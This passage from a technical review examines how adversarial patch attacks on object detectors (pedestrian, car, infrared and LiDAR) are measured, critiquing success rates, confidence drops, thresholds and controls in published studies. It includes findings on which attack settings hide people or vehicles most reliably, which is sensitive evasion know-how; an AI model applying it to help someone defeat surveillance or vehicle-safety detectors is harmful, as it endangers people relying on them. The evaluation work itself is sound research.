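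They then switched off this sequence-level optimisation and measured three outcomes. A frame counted as a miss if the confidence was below 0.3 or the overlap with the person was below 0.1. Peak confidence was the mean confidence over the 10% of frames with the highest confidence in each video. A video counted as fully concealed only if both confidence and overlap stayed below these limits in every frame.

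| Test | Sequence-level optimisation | Frames missed | Peak confidence | Videos fully concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | on | 94.7% | 0.22 | 73.6% |
| Digital | off | 86.1% | 0.42 | 43.1% |
| Physical | on | 86.2% | 0.52 | 39.6% |
| Physical | off | 71.3% | 0.77 | 4.2% |

Putting more weight on the most visible frames coincided with lower peak confidence and more misses, so the two goals did not conflict here. The biggest effect was on full concealment, which depends on the single most visible frame. When the optimisation was switched off in the physical test, frame-level success fell by 15 percentage points, while the number of fully concealed videos fell by almost 90%.

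The result may not be due to the weights alone, because the comparison removed sequence-level optimisation as a whole, which may involve other changes. Frames that the detector already missed may also have become slightly more visible in exchange for lower peaks. The table would not show this, because Zhou and colleagues do not report the mean confidence over all frames.

### Why a narrow miss may not last

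With a confidence threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.05 both count as misses in a still image. The difference matters in a video because the score changes from frame to frame, and how far it sits below the threshold determines how often it rises above it again.

As an illustration, suppose that an object's score varies between frames in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the threshold is 0.50. The share of frames in which the detector misses the object is then:

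miss rate = Φ((0.50 − mean score) / 0.1)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a normally distributed value lies less than a given number of standard deviations above its mean.

| Mean score | Margin | Frames missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −0.05 | 31% |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 69% |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 93% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 99% |

Near the threshold, a deeper drop in confidence produces many more misses. Lowering the mean from 0.55 to 0.45 adds 38 percentage points to the miss rate, but lowering it from 0.35 to 0.25 adds only six. At that point, an attacker who wants misses at this threshold would gain more by working on another object.

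Variation also narrows the gap between the two attacks on the four pedestrians. In the still image, the detector missed none of them under Attack A and two under Attack B. With variation added under the same assumptions, it misses each pedestrian in about 31% of frames under Attack A. Under Attack B, it misses two of them in 69% of frames and the other two almost never, an average of 35%.

Real scores lie between 0 and 1 and need not follow a normal distribution. Neighbouring frames are also alike, so misses tend to come in runs. If frames were independent and the detector missed 86.2% of them, a 100-frame clip would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of full concealment. Zhou and colleagues found full concealment in 39.6% of their physical videos at that miss rate, so the misses must have clustered in some of the videos.

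The paper's comparison with an earlier clothing attack, AdvTexture, shows the effect of unstable confidence scores. In digital tests, AdvTexture caused misses in 80.7% of frames but achieved complete concealment in only 36.8% of videos. In one 327-frame example, the detector's confidence repeatedly swung between low and high values under AdvTexture but stayed near zero under the paper's attack.

Pushing confidence further below the detection threshold takes extra optimisation. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) follows one image as the attack adds noise to it. From the 75th iteration, a detector with a threshold of 0.50 found nothing, but a detector with a threshold of 0.25 still reported objects. In another image, where an orange's box lay inside a person's, the attack took about 580 iterations to remove every detection even at 0.50.

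Some attacks stop as soon as they succeed. To compare patch sizes, Zhu and colleagues enlarged the patches of competing methods until each attack succeeded at a confidence threshold of 0.3. This is a reasonable way to find the smallest effective patch, but the scores may be just below the threshold, so a small change in the image could make the detector find the object again.

A patch can lose all of its effect on the miss count when it is printed. Pavlitskaya and colleagues printed patches that had worked on image files and found that no score fell below 0.50, so the detector missed no objects. Their explanation is that they had varied only the patch's position during training, though a loss without a margin could also have contributed. After they added random changes in colour, contrast, rotation and size, they reported a success rate of 56.1%, compared with 73.5% in the digital tests.

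### The infrared walking test

Yong and colleagues also tested one of their heat-blocking shapes physically, at several thresholds. A person carrying it walked from 45 metres to 15 metres from the camera, and YOLOv3 searched each frame for people. The attack success rate depended heavily on both distance and threshold:

| Distance | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
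| 35–45 m | 10% | 92% | 100% |
| 25–35 m | 11% | 60% | 88% |
| 15–25 m | 4% | 16% | 31% |

Subtracting neighbouring columns gives the share of frames in each score range. At 35–45 metres, 82% of frames had a score between 0.1 and 0.3, and none reached 0.5. At 15–25 metres, 69% of frames had a score of 0.5 or more. If a frame with no box scores 0, the mean score was between 0.11 and 0.30 at the longer distance and between 0.40 and 0.81 at the shorter one.

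The attack was optimised to push the score below 0.1, which is 0.4 below the detection threshold of 0.5. In front of the camera, only 4% to 11% of frames had a score that low. At 35–45 metres, the margin was still large enough for the detector to miss the person in every frame, but at 15–25 metres it detected the person in some frames. Yong and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to the greater detail visible at close range.

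The table has no miss rates for a person walking without the shape. In separate trials at 20 to 40 metres, the detector consistently found an unpatched person standing beside the attacker, so distance alone is unlikely to explain the misses. Distance may still have lowered the walker's scores, and the size of the confidence drop at each distance is unknown.

Other tests, at 20 metres, gave a real case similar to the four-pedestrian example. When the person moved, the success rate was 12% at a threshold of 0.3 and 74% at 0.5. When the camera moved, it was 24% at 0.3 and 44% at 0.5. Camera motion spread the scores more widely, so more frames fell below 0.3 and more stayed above 0.5. An evaluator who tested only at 0.3 would conclude that the attack works better with a moving camera than with a moving person, and one who tested only at 0.5 would conclude the opposite.

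### When the two goals agree

Lowering confidence further and causing more misses are competing goals when one patch has to work on several objects or frames and cannot make the detector miss them all. They don't conflict for a single object, since lowering the highest score of its well-placed boxes can never turn a miss back into a detection, or when an attack is strong enough to bring every object's score far below any likely threshold.

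Even then, the two goals are mathematically the same if every threshold from 0 to 1 matters equally. An object with score s is a miss at all thresholds above s, which make up a share 1 − s of the range. Averaged over all thresholds and objects, therefore:

average miss rate = 1 − mean score

For the four pedestrians, this gives a miss rate of 10% on the clean image, 45% under Attack A and 32.5% under Attack B. The increases of 35 and 22.5 percentage points equal the mean confidence drops of 0.35 and 0.225. An attacker who minimises the mean score therefore also maximises the miss rate averaged over all possible thresholds.

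That argument weakens as the threshold becomes less uncertain. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.80 (the defaults of the two detectors that Eykholt and colleagues tested), Attack A still causes more misses on average (45% against 32%). If the range narrows to between 0.40 and 0.60, Attack B causes more (37.5% against 25%).

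## Measuring the confidence drop itself

In the earlier examples, the mean confidence drop was the average clean score minus the average attacked score. All four pedestrians started at 0.90, so an evaluator would rank the attacks the same way by absolute or percentage drop. Real objects start at different scores, and one that starts at 0.95 can lose almost twice as much as one that starts at 0.50.

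Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) wanted to hide cars from an object detector for aerial images. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, they argued that neither AP nor the attack success rate directly measures a patch's effect on objectness, so they introduced two measures that take the clean score into account.

### Absolute and relative drops

Let s be an object's clean score, s′ its attacked score and n the number of objects. The absolute mean drop is:

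mean drop = (1/n) × Σ (s − s′)

The average objectness reduction rate (AORR) divides each object's drop by its clean score before averaging:

AORR = (1/n) × Σ (s − s′) / s

The objectness score ratio (OSR) compares two averages:

OSR = mean attacked score / mean clean score

A stronger attack has a higher AORR and a lower OSR. Du and colleagues applied both to objectness, but the formulas work equally well with a class confidence.

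| Car | Clean score | Attacked score | Drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 50% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 25% |
| C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 80% |
| Average | 0.733 | 0.383 | 0.35 | 51.7% |

The mean drop is 0.35, the AORR is 0.517 and the OSR is 0.383 / 0.733 = 0.523. This OSR means the average score fell by 47.7%, slightly less than the AORR of 51.7%. The AORR is higher because it counts every car's percentage drop equally, and car C, which had the lowest clean score, lost the largest share of it. The OSR gives more weight to cars with high clean scores.

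Absolute and relative drops can give different pictures of an attack's effect. *ARMOR* reports average confidence scores for several detectors under the same attack patch. With simulated bad weather, the undefended detector's average fell from 0.63 to 0.23. Without the simulated weather, a detector fine-tuned on images of the same street fell from 0.96 to 0.36. The absolute drops are 0.40 and 0.60, but both detectors lost about 63% of their confidence. Judging how close the cars came to being missed requires the scores themselves, because the same percentage loss led to different final scores.

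Relative measures become unreliable when the clean score is low. *ARMOR* also tested a small detector, YOLOv11n, that had not been fine-tuned on the street. Its average confidence was 0.12 on clean images and 0.13 on attacked ones, which gives an OSR of 1.08. The detector had almost no confidence to lose, so this ratio is not evidence of robustness. Du and colleagues avoided the problem in their digital tests by computing AORR only over cars that the detector had found in the clean image with an objectness of at least 0.5.

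### Why AORR needs paired images

AORR needs each object's clean and attacked scores from the same scene. If an evaluator mistakenly swapped the attacked scores of cars A and C, giving A 0.10 and C 0.45, the AORR would fall from 0.517 to 0.413. The mean drop and the OSR would stay the same, because they depend only on the average clean score and the average attacked score.

Pairing clean and patched images is easy in a digital test, because the car, light and camera position are identical in both. In a physical test, the evaluator films the car once with the printed patch and once without it, and no frame in one video corresponds exactly to a frame in the other. Woo and Lee, who use both measures, point out that the viewpoint, light and positions of the car and camera all change between recordings.

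OSR doesn't need pairs because it averages each video separately, so the videos can have different lengths. At one of their two filming locations, Du and colleagues had 4,699 frames with patches and only 526 without.

However, any other difference between the videos also affects the OSR. Suppose an unpatched car scores 0.90 in sunlight and 0.60 in shade, and a patch halves its score in either light. If the evaluator films the unpatched car in sunlight and the patched car in shade, the OSR is 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33, instead of the 0.50 it would be in matching light.

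An average does not show how many scores fell below the threshold, so Du and colleagues also count the frames with scores above it, using a measure they call the normalised detection rate.

### Averaging over images or over objects

If images contain different numbers of objects, the evaluator must decide whether each image or each object counts equally. Suppose one image has a single car that loses 80% of its score, and another has four cars that each lose 20%. The average drop is 50% if each image counts equally and 32% if each object does.

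- Averaging over the five cars gives (0.80 + 4 × 0.20) / 5 = 0.32.
- Averaging within each image first, and then over the two images, gives (0.80 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.50.

The published formula for AORR does not settle which average to use. With N images and E_j cars in image j, Du and colleagues print it as:

AORR = 1 / (N × E_j) × Σ over images j, Σ over cars in image j, of (s − s′) / s

Here E_j stands outside the sum over images, so j has no value there. If every image has the same number of cars, N × E_j is the total number of cars and both averages agree. If the counts differ, a reader could move 1/E_j inside the sum, which gives the average over images, or replace N × E_j with the total number of cars, which gives the average over objects. Left as written, the formula would give 0.80 or 0.20 in the example, depending on which image's count the reader used.

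Woo and Lee's version is also ambiguous about whether to average over objects or images. Averaging over objects describes the typical car but can let a few crowded scenes dominate the result, which averaging over images prevents. Either is reasonable, but two AORR values are comparable only if they were averaged the same way.

### Finding the same object after the attack

An evaluator also has to decide which box in the attacked image belongs to which object. In their digital tests, Du and colleagues ran the detector on the clean images with an objectness threshold of 0.5, removed false positives by hand, and used the remaining boxes as the reference. They then added the patches and ran the detector again with a threshold close to zero. For each reference box, they took the highest-scoring new box that overlapped it enough.

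The near-zero threshold is necessary because a normal threshold removes the scores that the evaluator wants to measure. In one of their photographs, a printed pattern around a car lowered the car's objectness from 0.914 to 0.288. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would have returned no box for the car, and the evaluator would have known only that its score was below 0.5.

Du and colleagues do not say how much overlap is sufficient, although the threshold can change the result. Suppose an attack lowers the confidence of a car's box to 0.20, while a neighbouring car has a box with confidence 0.85 whose IoU with the first car's reference box is 0.15. If the evaluator accepts any IoU above 0.1, the first car gets its neighbour's score of 0.85 and appears almost unaffected. If the evaluator requires an IoU of 0.5, the first car gets its own score of 0.20.

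When an attack moves a box without lowering its score, a strict matching requirement can leave the box unmatched. The evaluator may then record a position error as a loss of confidence.

Du and colleagues call their matching one-to-one, but the rule as described would let two neighbouring cars match the same box. This is most likely to matter in crowded scenes, such as the car park where they also tested patches. The cars there stood so close together that a pattern around one would have covered parts of others.

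### When no box remains

Even with a confidence threshold close to zero, the detector may produce no box that overlaps the object enough. Du and colleagues give no rule for this case. An evaluator could give the object a score of zero or leave it out of the average.

The choice matters more at higher thresholds. Suppose five cars have clean scores of 0.90, and their highest scores after an attack are 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.04 and 0.01. The true mean drop is 0.62, but an evaluator who sees only the boxes above a threshold would get these results:

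| Threshold used for measuring | Cars with a box | Mean drop, missing boxes scored as zero | Mean drop, missing boxes left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

Scoring the missing boxes as zero overstates the drop, because their real scores were slightly higher. If the boxes are missing only because of the threshold, the error can't exceed the threshold multiplied by the share of objects without a box. At a threshold of 0.10, that limit is 0.04 and the actual error is 0.01. Leaving those objects out understates the drop by much more, because it removes the cars that lost the most confidence.

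Some papers report average confidences so low that they must include very low scores. In *ARMOR*, the undefended detector gave cars with printed patches an average confidence of 0.01, which would be impossible if the average covered only boxes that passed a threshold of 0.50. The researchers don't explain how they scored missing boxes, so the near-zero values could be real detector outputs, assigned zeros or a mixture of both.

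### Averaging only the survivors

Leaving missed objects out of the mean confidence drop can make a stronger attack look weaker. Suppose four cars start at 0.90 and the detection threshold is 0.50. A moderate attack lowers their scores to 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.54. A stronger one lowers every score further, to 0.75, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The mean drop over all four cars rises from 0.24 to 0.56, but the mean over cars still detected falls from 0.24 to 0.15 because only the least affected car remains.

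When confidence is averaged only over objects that are still detected, the attack itself determines which objects enter the average. This selection effect complicates the confidence results in *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detectors that use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points. One of the simulated attacks deletes points in a sector centred on a target vehicle, and it succeeds if no predicted box overlaps the vehicle with an IoU of at least 0.7. Zhang and colleagues then analyse the confidence of the surviving detections. They compare the peaks of the clean and attacked score distributions, so their figures are gaps between the most common scores rather than mean drops.

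In the 10° sector, the simulation deletes 97% of the points. In the 20° sector, it deletes all of them:

| Detector | Missed at 10° | Gap between peaks at 10° | Missed at 20° | Gap between peaks at 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 90% | 0.614 | 100% | 0.158 |
| LoGoNet | 84% | 0.682 | 100% | 0.063 |
| PHiM | 87% | 0.363 | 99% | 0.058 |
| PTT | 68% | 0.594 | 99% | 0.759 |

For CenterPoint, LoGoNet and PHiM, the attack that hides almost every vehicle has a much smaller effect on the confidence of the vehicles still detected. If every target had started at 0.90 and the gaps were mean drops, CenterPoint's drop among the vehicles still detected would be 0.614 at 10° and 0.158 at 20°. Counting missed vehicles as having zero confidence would make the drop about 0.87 at 10° and almost 0.90 at 20°, so the 20° drop would become the larger one.

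If the success rate rounds to 100%, fewer than one target in 200 was still detected, so the position of the peak at 20° may depend on a few detections. Some of the vehicles still detected may have been large or close enough to have points outside the deleted sector, in which case the attack barely affected them.

PTT's gap grew from 0.594 to 0.759, and the other three detectors in the analysis that combine several frames also had larger gaps at 20°. These four detectors may have used information from earlier frames to retain weak detections. Averaging only over the objects still detected therefore does not always make the stronger attack look weaker, and an evaluator cannot correct for the effect of this averaging without knowing what happened to the missed objects.

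Zhang and colleagues conclude that most detections that survive the attack have much lower confidence than the same detections on clean data. This result leaves out targets the detector missed. To describe an attack's effect on all targets, an evaluator would need to report the share of targets with no matching box and a mean confidence that includes those targets.

### How much a random patch lowers the score

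Like Thys and colleagues, Du and colleagues mainly minimised the highest objectness score in the image. They used random patches to control for the effect of having any patch there.

The detector was YOLOv3, trained to find cars in overhead images. The Side Street images came from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and the Car Park images came from a drone at 60 metres. The tests used 63 Side Street images and 65 Car Park images, with patches either on the car's roof or in three strips around the car.

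In the table, the last column gives the share of the objectness remaining under a random patch that the optimised patch also removed:

| Scene and position | AORR, optimised | AORR, random | Difference | Further reduction beyond random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side Street, roof | 0.712 | 0.290 | 0.422 | 59% |
| Side Street, around the car | 0.814 | 0.220 | 0.594 | 76% |
| Car Park, roof | 0.878 | 0.513 | 0.365 | 75% |

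The highest AORR, 0.878 in Car Park, is partly due to the scene, where even a random patch removed about half of the objectness, or 58% as much as the optimised patch. In Side Street, the random roof patch removed 41% as much as the optimised one. Reporting 0.878 without the random-patch result would therefore overstate the optimised pattern's effect.

There is no single correct way to remove the control's effect. If the random patch's effect is subtracted from the optimised patch's, optimisation added the least in Car Park, at 0.365. But the random patch alone removed half of the objectness there, leaving less for the optimised pattern to remove. As a share of what remained, optimisation had a larger effect in Car Park than on the roofs in Side Street.

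The control, random strips placed around the car rather than on it, lowered the car's objectness by 22%, so its effect can't be due only to covering the car. The detector also seems to use the area around a car, and even a meaningless pattern there makes it less confident.

The control's effect also varies with the test conditions. When Du and colleagues added simulated weather to the Car Park images, the AORR fell from 0.878 to 0.768 for the optimised patch and from 0.513 to 0.294 for the random control, so the optimised patch's advantage grew from 0.365 to 0.474. An evaluator who used the fair-weather control for both tests would wrongly conclude that the advantage had shrunk.

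Woo and Lee, who also report mAP, repeated the digital test on Side Street with very similar results. Optimised patches had an AORR of 0.726 on the roof and 0.855 around the car, compared with 0.291 and 0.207 for random patches. The two tests differed more for random strips in simulated weather, where AORR fell to 0.107 in Woo and Lee's test but rose from 0.220 to 0.291 in the original. Repeating the test with many random patterns and weather samples would show how much of this difference is due to chance.

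### Printed patches without a control

Du and colleagues then printed the optimised patches and filmed three cars with and without them. Lower values mean a larger loss of confidence:

| Scene | Car | Patch position | Light and motion | Mean OSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side Street | Grey | roof | sun and shade, moving | 0.343 |
| Side Street | Grey | roof | sun, static | 0.251 |
| Side Street | Grey | roof | shade, static | 0.255 |
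| Side Street | Grey | around the car | sun, static | 0.429 |
| Side Street | White | roof | sun and shade, moving | 0.286 |
| Side Street | White | roof | sun, static | 0.285 |
| Side Street | White | roof | shade, static | 0.197 |
| Side Street | White | around the car | sun, static | 0.748 |
| Car Park | Grey | roof | sun, static | 0.509 |
| Car Park | Blue | roof | shade, static | 0.208 |
| Car Park | White | roof | sun, static | 0.746 |

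The OSR ranged from 0.197 to 0.748, so the average objectness fell by 25% to 80%. The paper's text gives the upper end as 85%, slightly more than its table supports.

In the digital Side Street test, the pattern around the car was more effective than the roof patch, but when printed, it was less effective than the roof patch on both cars. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch moves with the car and stays visible, while a pattern on the ground depends more on exact placement and viewing angle. Their paper doesn't independently confirm the physical results, because it reports the same ones shown in this table and credits them to Du and colleagues.

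The digital reduction was larger in Car Park, but the physical effect on the two cars that appear in both scenes was weaker there. In sunlight, the grey car's OSR was 0.251 in Side Street and 0.509 in Car Park, and the white car's was 0.285 and 0.746. These comparisons call for caution because they involve only two cars and the researchers optimised a separate patch for each scene. Caution is also warranted because *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) tested patches in desert scenes and found physical attacks far harder to carry out than under the conditions of earlier studies.

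Du and colleagues did not film the cars with printed random patches, so their OSR values combine the effect of the optimised pattern with that of having any patch there. Their digital control suggests that the effect of having any patch could be large. In the digital Car Park test, random patches left an average of 49% of the objectness, less than the optimised printed patches left on the grey car (51%) or the white one (75%). The comparison is rough because a printed patch usually looks duller and less sharp than a digital one, so a printed random patch might also have had less effect. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to film the same cars in the same light with a random patch on the roof.

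## Measuring misses across confidence thresholds

A mean confidence drop does not show how many objects the detector missed, even when a control patch is part of the test. To find that out, evaluators choose a confidence threshold and count misses. They usually report an attack success rate (ASR):

ASR at threshold t = objects missed at t / objects counted

The formula does not specify which objects belong in the denominator, how badly placed a box must be before its object counts as missed, or what t should be.

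### Which objects go in the denominator

Suppose a test set contains 100 cars and the threshold is 0.50. The detector detects 80 cars in the clean images, 60 when every car carries an unoptimised control patch, and 30 when every car carries the adversarial patch. For simplicity, assume the 30 are among the 60 and the 60 are among the 80.

| Objects counted | Missed under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
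| All cars | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| Cars detected when clean | 50 of 80 | 62.5% |
| Cars detected under the control patch | 30 of 60 | 50% |

If a detector misses 20 of 100 cars without an attack, dividing the misses under attack by all 100 cars counts those 20 toward the attack's score. An attack with no effect would score 20%, and it would score higher against a worse detector.

Counting only the objects detected in the clean image removes this problem. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) does this for decals on vehicle roofs, tested in simulated aerial images. A vehicle counts as attackable if the detector finds it in the clean image with confidence and IoU both at least 0.50. If no vehicle is attackable, the paper reports the ASR as undefined, since reporting zero would make a model that finds nothing look perfectly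 robust. The rule was needed for a model that marks image regions matching a text description, because it located no vehicle well enough in the clean images when given "a vehicle seen from above".

This denominator still credits the attack with cars that disappear because something covers part of them. Pavlitskaya and colleagues therefore compared each attacked image with the same image containing a plain white patch. Their success rate for one image is:

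success = max(0, 1 − detections with the adversarial patch / detections with the white patch)

They averaged this over all images. Replacing white with other colours made no significant difference.

The formula counts boxes without matching them to objects, so a false detection can cancel out a missed object. Setting negative values to zero also biases the average upwards. For example, two images might each have four detections with the white patch, but two and six with the adversarial patch. Their scores are 50% and 0%, so the average is 25%, although the total number of detections hasn't changed.

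### Subtracting the control

Shrestha and colleagues use a control differently. They calculate an ASR for the attack and another for an unoptimised design of the same size on the same vehicles, and subtract:

net attack success = ASR of the attack − ASR of the control

In the example, the control hides 20 of the 80 cars detected in clean images, or 25%, so net attack success is 62.5% − 25% = 37.5%. If all the cars were in one image, the white-patch method would give 50%, because it divides the same 30 cars by the 60 still detected under the control instead of by the original 80.

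The control matters most when an attack is weak. Across the four detectors that Shrestha and colleagues tested, their two main decals had ASRs between 2.9% and 6.8%, while the controls had ASRs between 1.1% and 4.9%. In the closest case, the optimised decal had an ASR of 5.3% and the control had 4.9%, so optimisation added only 0.4 percentage points. Shrestha and colleagues say the control accounts for between half and nine tenths of the raw rate, but the lower end is about a third based on the figures in their table.

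### What to report after zero successes

An ASR of 0% from a small test does not mean that the attack never works. Shrestha and colleagues photographed two die-cast model vehicles with and without a printed decal. In 21 pairs of photographs, the camera distance corresponded to the altitudes in their simulation. The detector found the vehicle in both photographs of every pair, so the ASR was 0%.

If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

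upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 21 trials, the upper bound is 13.3%. The attack succeeded in 12.1% of near-overhead views in the simulation, so the physical test cannot rule out that the printed decal works just as well. Twenty-four independent failures would have lowered the bound to 11.7%, just enough to exclude the simulated rate.

However, the 21 pairs came from only seven independent poses. If photographs from the same pose tend to succeed or fail together, there are effectively fewer than 21 independent trials. Treating each pose as one trial gives a much weaker bound of 0.35.

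The test also included three pairs outside the 21, which showed one of the vehicles from closer up. The vehicle was attackable in two of them, and the attack succeeded in one, where the vehicle's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356 and the detector missed it. The researchers report that they excluded these pairs because the distance was outside the simulated range.

Confidence can also fall when no misses are recorded. Here the mean drop over the 21 pairs was only 0.024, and most of it came from one pose, without which the mean drop was 0.003.

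### Counting frames and images

When a patched car is filmed, an evaluator often can't tell whether the detector would have found it in a given frame without the patch. The normalised detection rate, which Du and colleagues used for their printed patches, avoids this problem by comparing whole videos. It divides the share of patched frames in which the detector finds the car by the share of unpatched frames in which it does.

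If the detector finds the car in 30% of patched frames and 80% of unpatched ones, the normalised detection rate is 0.375. A lower rate means a stronger attack. The 0.375 equals one minus the 62.5% ASR in the example with 100 cars, but the two measures match in this way only if the patch never helps the detector find a car it would otherwise have missed. Like the objectness score ratio, the normalised detection rate also changes if the light differs between the two videos.

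Neither measure shows whether the misses occur in consecutive frames. In a test with a car approaching a pedestrian at about 7 km/h, Cao and colleagues measured the longest run of frames in which the detector missed the pedestrian completely. It was 69 frames (2.3 seconds) for their patch and between 5 and 12 frames for three earlier patches.

The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes two more measures for attacks that hide objects. The image-level blind degree is the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object above the threshold. The instance-level blind degree is the average number of objects it still finds per image. Despite the names, lower values mean a stronger attack.

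Suppose one image shows four people and another shows one, and the detector finds all five when no patch is present. Attack C hides the lone person and one of the four. Attack D hides three of the four but not the lone person.

| Measure | Attack C | Attack D | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR over all five people | 40% | 60% | D |
| ASR averaged over the two images | 62.5% | 37.5% | C |
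| Image-level blind degree | 0.5 | 1.0 | C |
| Instance-level blind degree | 1.5 | 1.0 | D |

The image-level blind degree is 1.0 for Attack D, the same as with no attack, because the detector still detects at least one person in each image. The instance-level value falls from 2.5 to 1.0, but it has no fixed maximum, so it is hard to compare between datasets with different numbers of people. Dividing it by its value with no attack solves this. For Attack D, this gives 1.0 / 2.5 = 0.4, which is one minus the ASR over all five people.

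### How much overlap counts as a detection

The usual rule also counts a badly placed box as a miss, so an attack can succeed at every confidence threshold without lowering the score.

The Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR) of Cao and colleagues excludes such cases by requiring that no reported box overlaps the person. But it counts an image as a success if even one person in it is hidden. PASR is therefore stricter than ordinary ASR about each person but more lenient about each image. If four people in an image each have an independent 10% chance of disappearing, the image has a 34% chance of counting as a success.

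The results for YOLOv3, averaged over eight datasets, show both effects. The optimised patches in this table were trained on YOLOv2:

| Patch | ASR | PASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.1% | 17.0% |
| AdvTshirt, an earlier clothing pattern | 32.6% | 39.8% |
| T-SEA | 52.3% | 36.2% |
| Cao and colleagues | 67.4% | 50.2% |

T-SEA scores much higher than AdvTshirt on ASR but slightly lower on PASR. Many of T-SEA's successes by the usual rule probably left a badly placed box on the person. The random patch has a higher PASR than ASR, most likely because under PASR one hidden person is enough for a whole image to count as a success. The gap between the two columns therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the overlap criterion. To isolate it, the researchers would have to report the share of people, rather than images, with no overlapping box.

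Because PASR requires zero overlap to count a miss, it can undercount misses in a crowd. A box around one person may overlap a neighbour whom the detector has missed entirely, and PASR would count that neighbour as detected.

PASR also needs a stated confidence threshold, because a lower threshold leaves more boxes in the output, and any one of them can make a successful attack count as a failure.

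### The ASR-threshold curve

Yong and colleagues criticise earlier attacks on infrared detectors for reporting attack success rate (ASR) at one lenient confidence threshold, such as 0.7. They say that lowering the threshold to 0.4 can reduce an ASR from over 90% to below 20%. Because operators adjust thresholds to suit their needs, Yong and colleagues ask for a curve that plots ASR across all confidence thresholds.

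Their digital comparison tested the heat-blocking shapes against three earlier attacks that also rely on the shape of a patch. It used YOLOv3 and about 120 pedestrians from the test images of LLVIP, a dataset of street scenes. The ASR of the attack based on evolutionary search fell from about 95% at a threshold of 0.8 to 10% at 0.6, so testing only at 0.8 would have suggested that the attack hides almost everyone. Another attack, which builds its shape from a grid of pixels, was also very sensitive to the threshold.

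The methods have no setting that fixes a patch's final area, so the patches in this comparison differed in size. The curves therefore compare complete attacks rather than shapes of equal size.

The physical tests give another reason to report several thresholds. A person carrying one of the shapes stood or moved 20 metres from the camera under various conditions, including these four:

| Condition | ASR at 0.3 | ASR at 0.5 | ASR at 0.7 |
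|---|---|---|---|
| Camera shaking | 11% | 48% | 78% |
| Different clothing | 25% | 98% | 100% |
| Rear-view placement | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Standing still at night | 23% | 96% | 100% |

At a confidence threshold of 0.7, the attack appears to work perfectly in three of the four conditions, but this test is too easy to show how the three differ. At 0.3, the attack works about twice as often with rear-view placement as in the other two.

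In some reported misses, the detector's confidence falls only slightly below the threshold. Shrestha and colleagues show three simulated examples in which a decal hid a vehicle from a detector with a threshold of 0.50. The confidence scores were between 0.57 and 0.90 before the attacks and between 0.42 and 0.49 after them. With a threshold of 0.40, the detector would still have detected the vehicle in all three examples.

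### Testing only confident detections

Following earlier work, Yong and colleagues used only the pedestrians that the detector scored highest. This helps because the detector finds all of them in the clean images at any ordinary threshold, so the denominator is the same whether the evaluator counts all of these pedestrians or only those detected in the clean images.

It also means each score must fall further to produce a miss. At a threshold of 0.60, a pedestrian whose score starts at 0.99 is missed only after a drop of more than 0.39, while one whose score starts at 0.65 is missed after a drop of just over 0.05. By this reasoning, the curve would understate how often the attack hides ordinary pedestrians.

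But very confident detections may also be of people who are large in the image and fully visible, which could give the attack more room to place an effective shape than a distant or partly hidden pedestrian would. Results from the selected group can't show which effect is stronger. Testing a random sample and grouping the results by clean score would show this.

In the digital test, the researchers also optimised a separate shape for each image, and each image contained one person, so no shape had to work on more than one person. A single shape for all the pedestrians would probably have produced a lower curve. The optimiser stopped once the score had stayed below 0.1 for ten consecutive steps, so the curve shows little about how far below 0.1 the attack could have pushed the scores.

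### The area under the curve

The miss rate averaged over all thresholds, which is one minus the mean score, is also the area under the ASR-threshold curve if every object stays in the count. Each object needs a single score for this: the highest score of any box that overlaps it sufficiently and survives duplicate removal, or zero if there is no such box. Subtracting the area under the clean curve from the area under the attacked one gives:

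area between the curves = (1 − mean attacked score) − (1 − mean clean score) = mean confidence drop

For the four pedestrians in the earlier example, this area is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 under Attack A and 0.325 − 0.10 = 0.225 under Attack B. Attack A has the larger area even though only Attack B causes any misses at a threshold of 0.50, so the area can't replace the curve.

The relationship is useful when a paper reports only one of the two measures. Yong and colleagues report that their attack, at its default settings, lowers confidence on YOLOv3 by a mean of 0.718. No clean score can exceed 1, so the mean attacked score was at most 0.282, and the miss rate averaged over all thresholds was at least 71.8%.

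The two points on the curve give a rough estimate of mean confidence under the evolutionary attack. About 10% of the pedestrians scored below 0.6, 85% scored between 0.6 and 0.8, and 5% scored 0.8 or more. The mean would be 0.55 if every pedestrian scored at the bottom of their range and 0.79 if every pedestrian scored at the top. The mean confidence drop was therefore at most about 0.45, far less than the 0.718 for the new attack.

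The full area gives a threshold of 0.02 as much weight as one of 0.50, although few operators would use 0.02. An evaluator can instead measure the area between two realistic thresholds, a and b. This area equals the mean confidence drop after raising every score below a to a and lowering every score above b to b. If a is 0.40 and b is 0.60, a drop from 0.90 to 0.05 counts as 0.20, and a drop from 0.90 to 0.65 counts as 0.

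### When the denominator changes with the threshold

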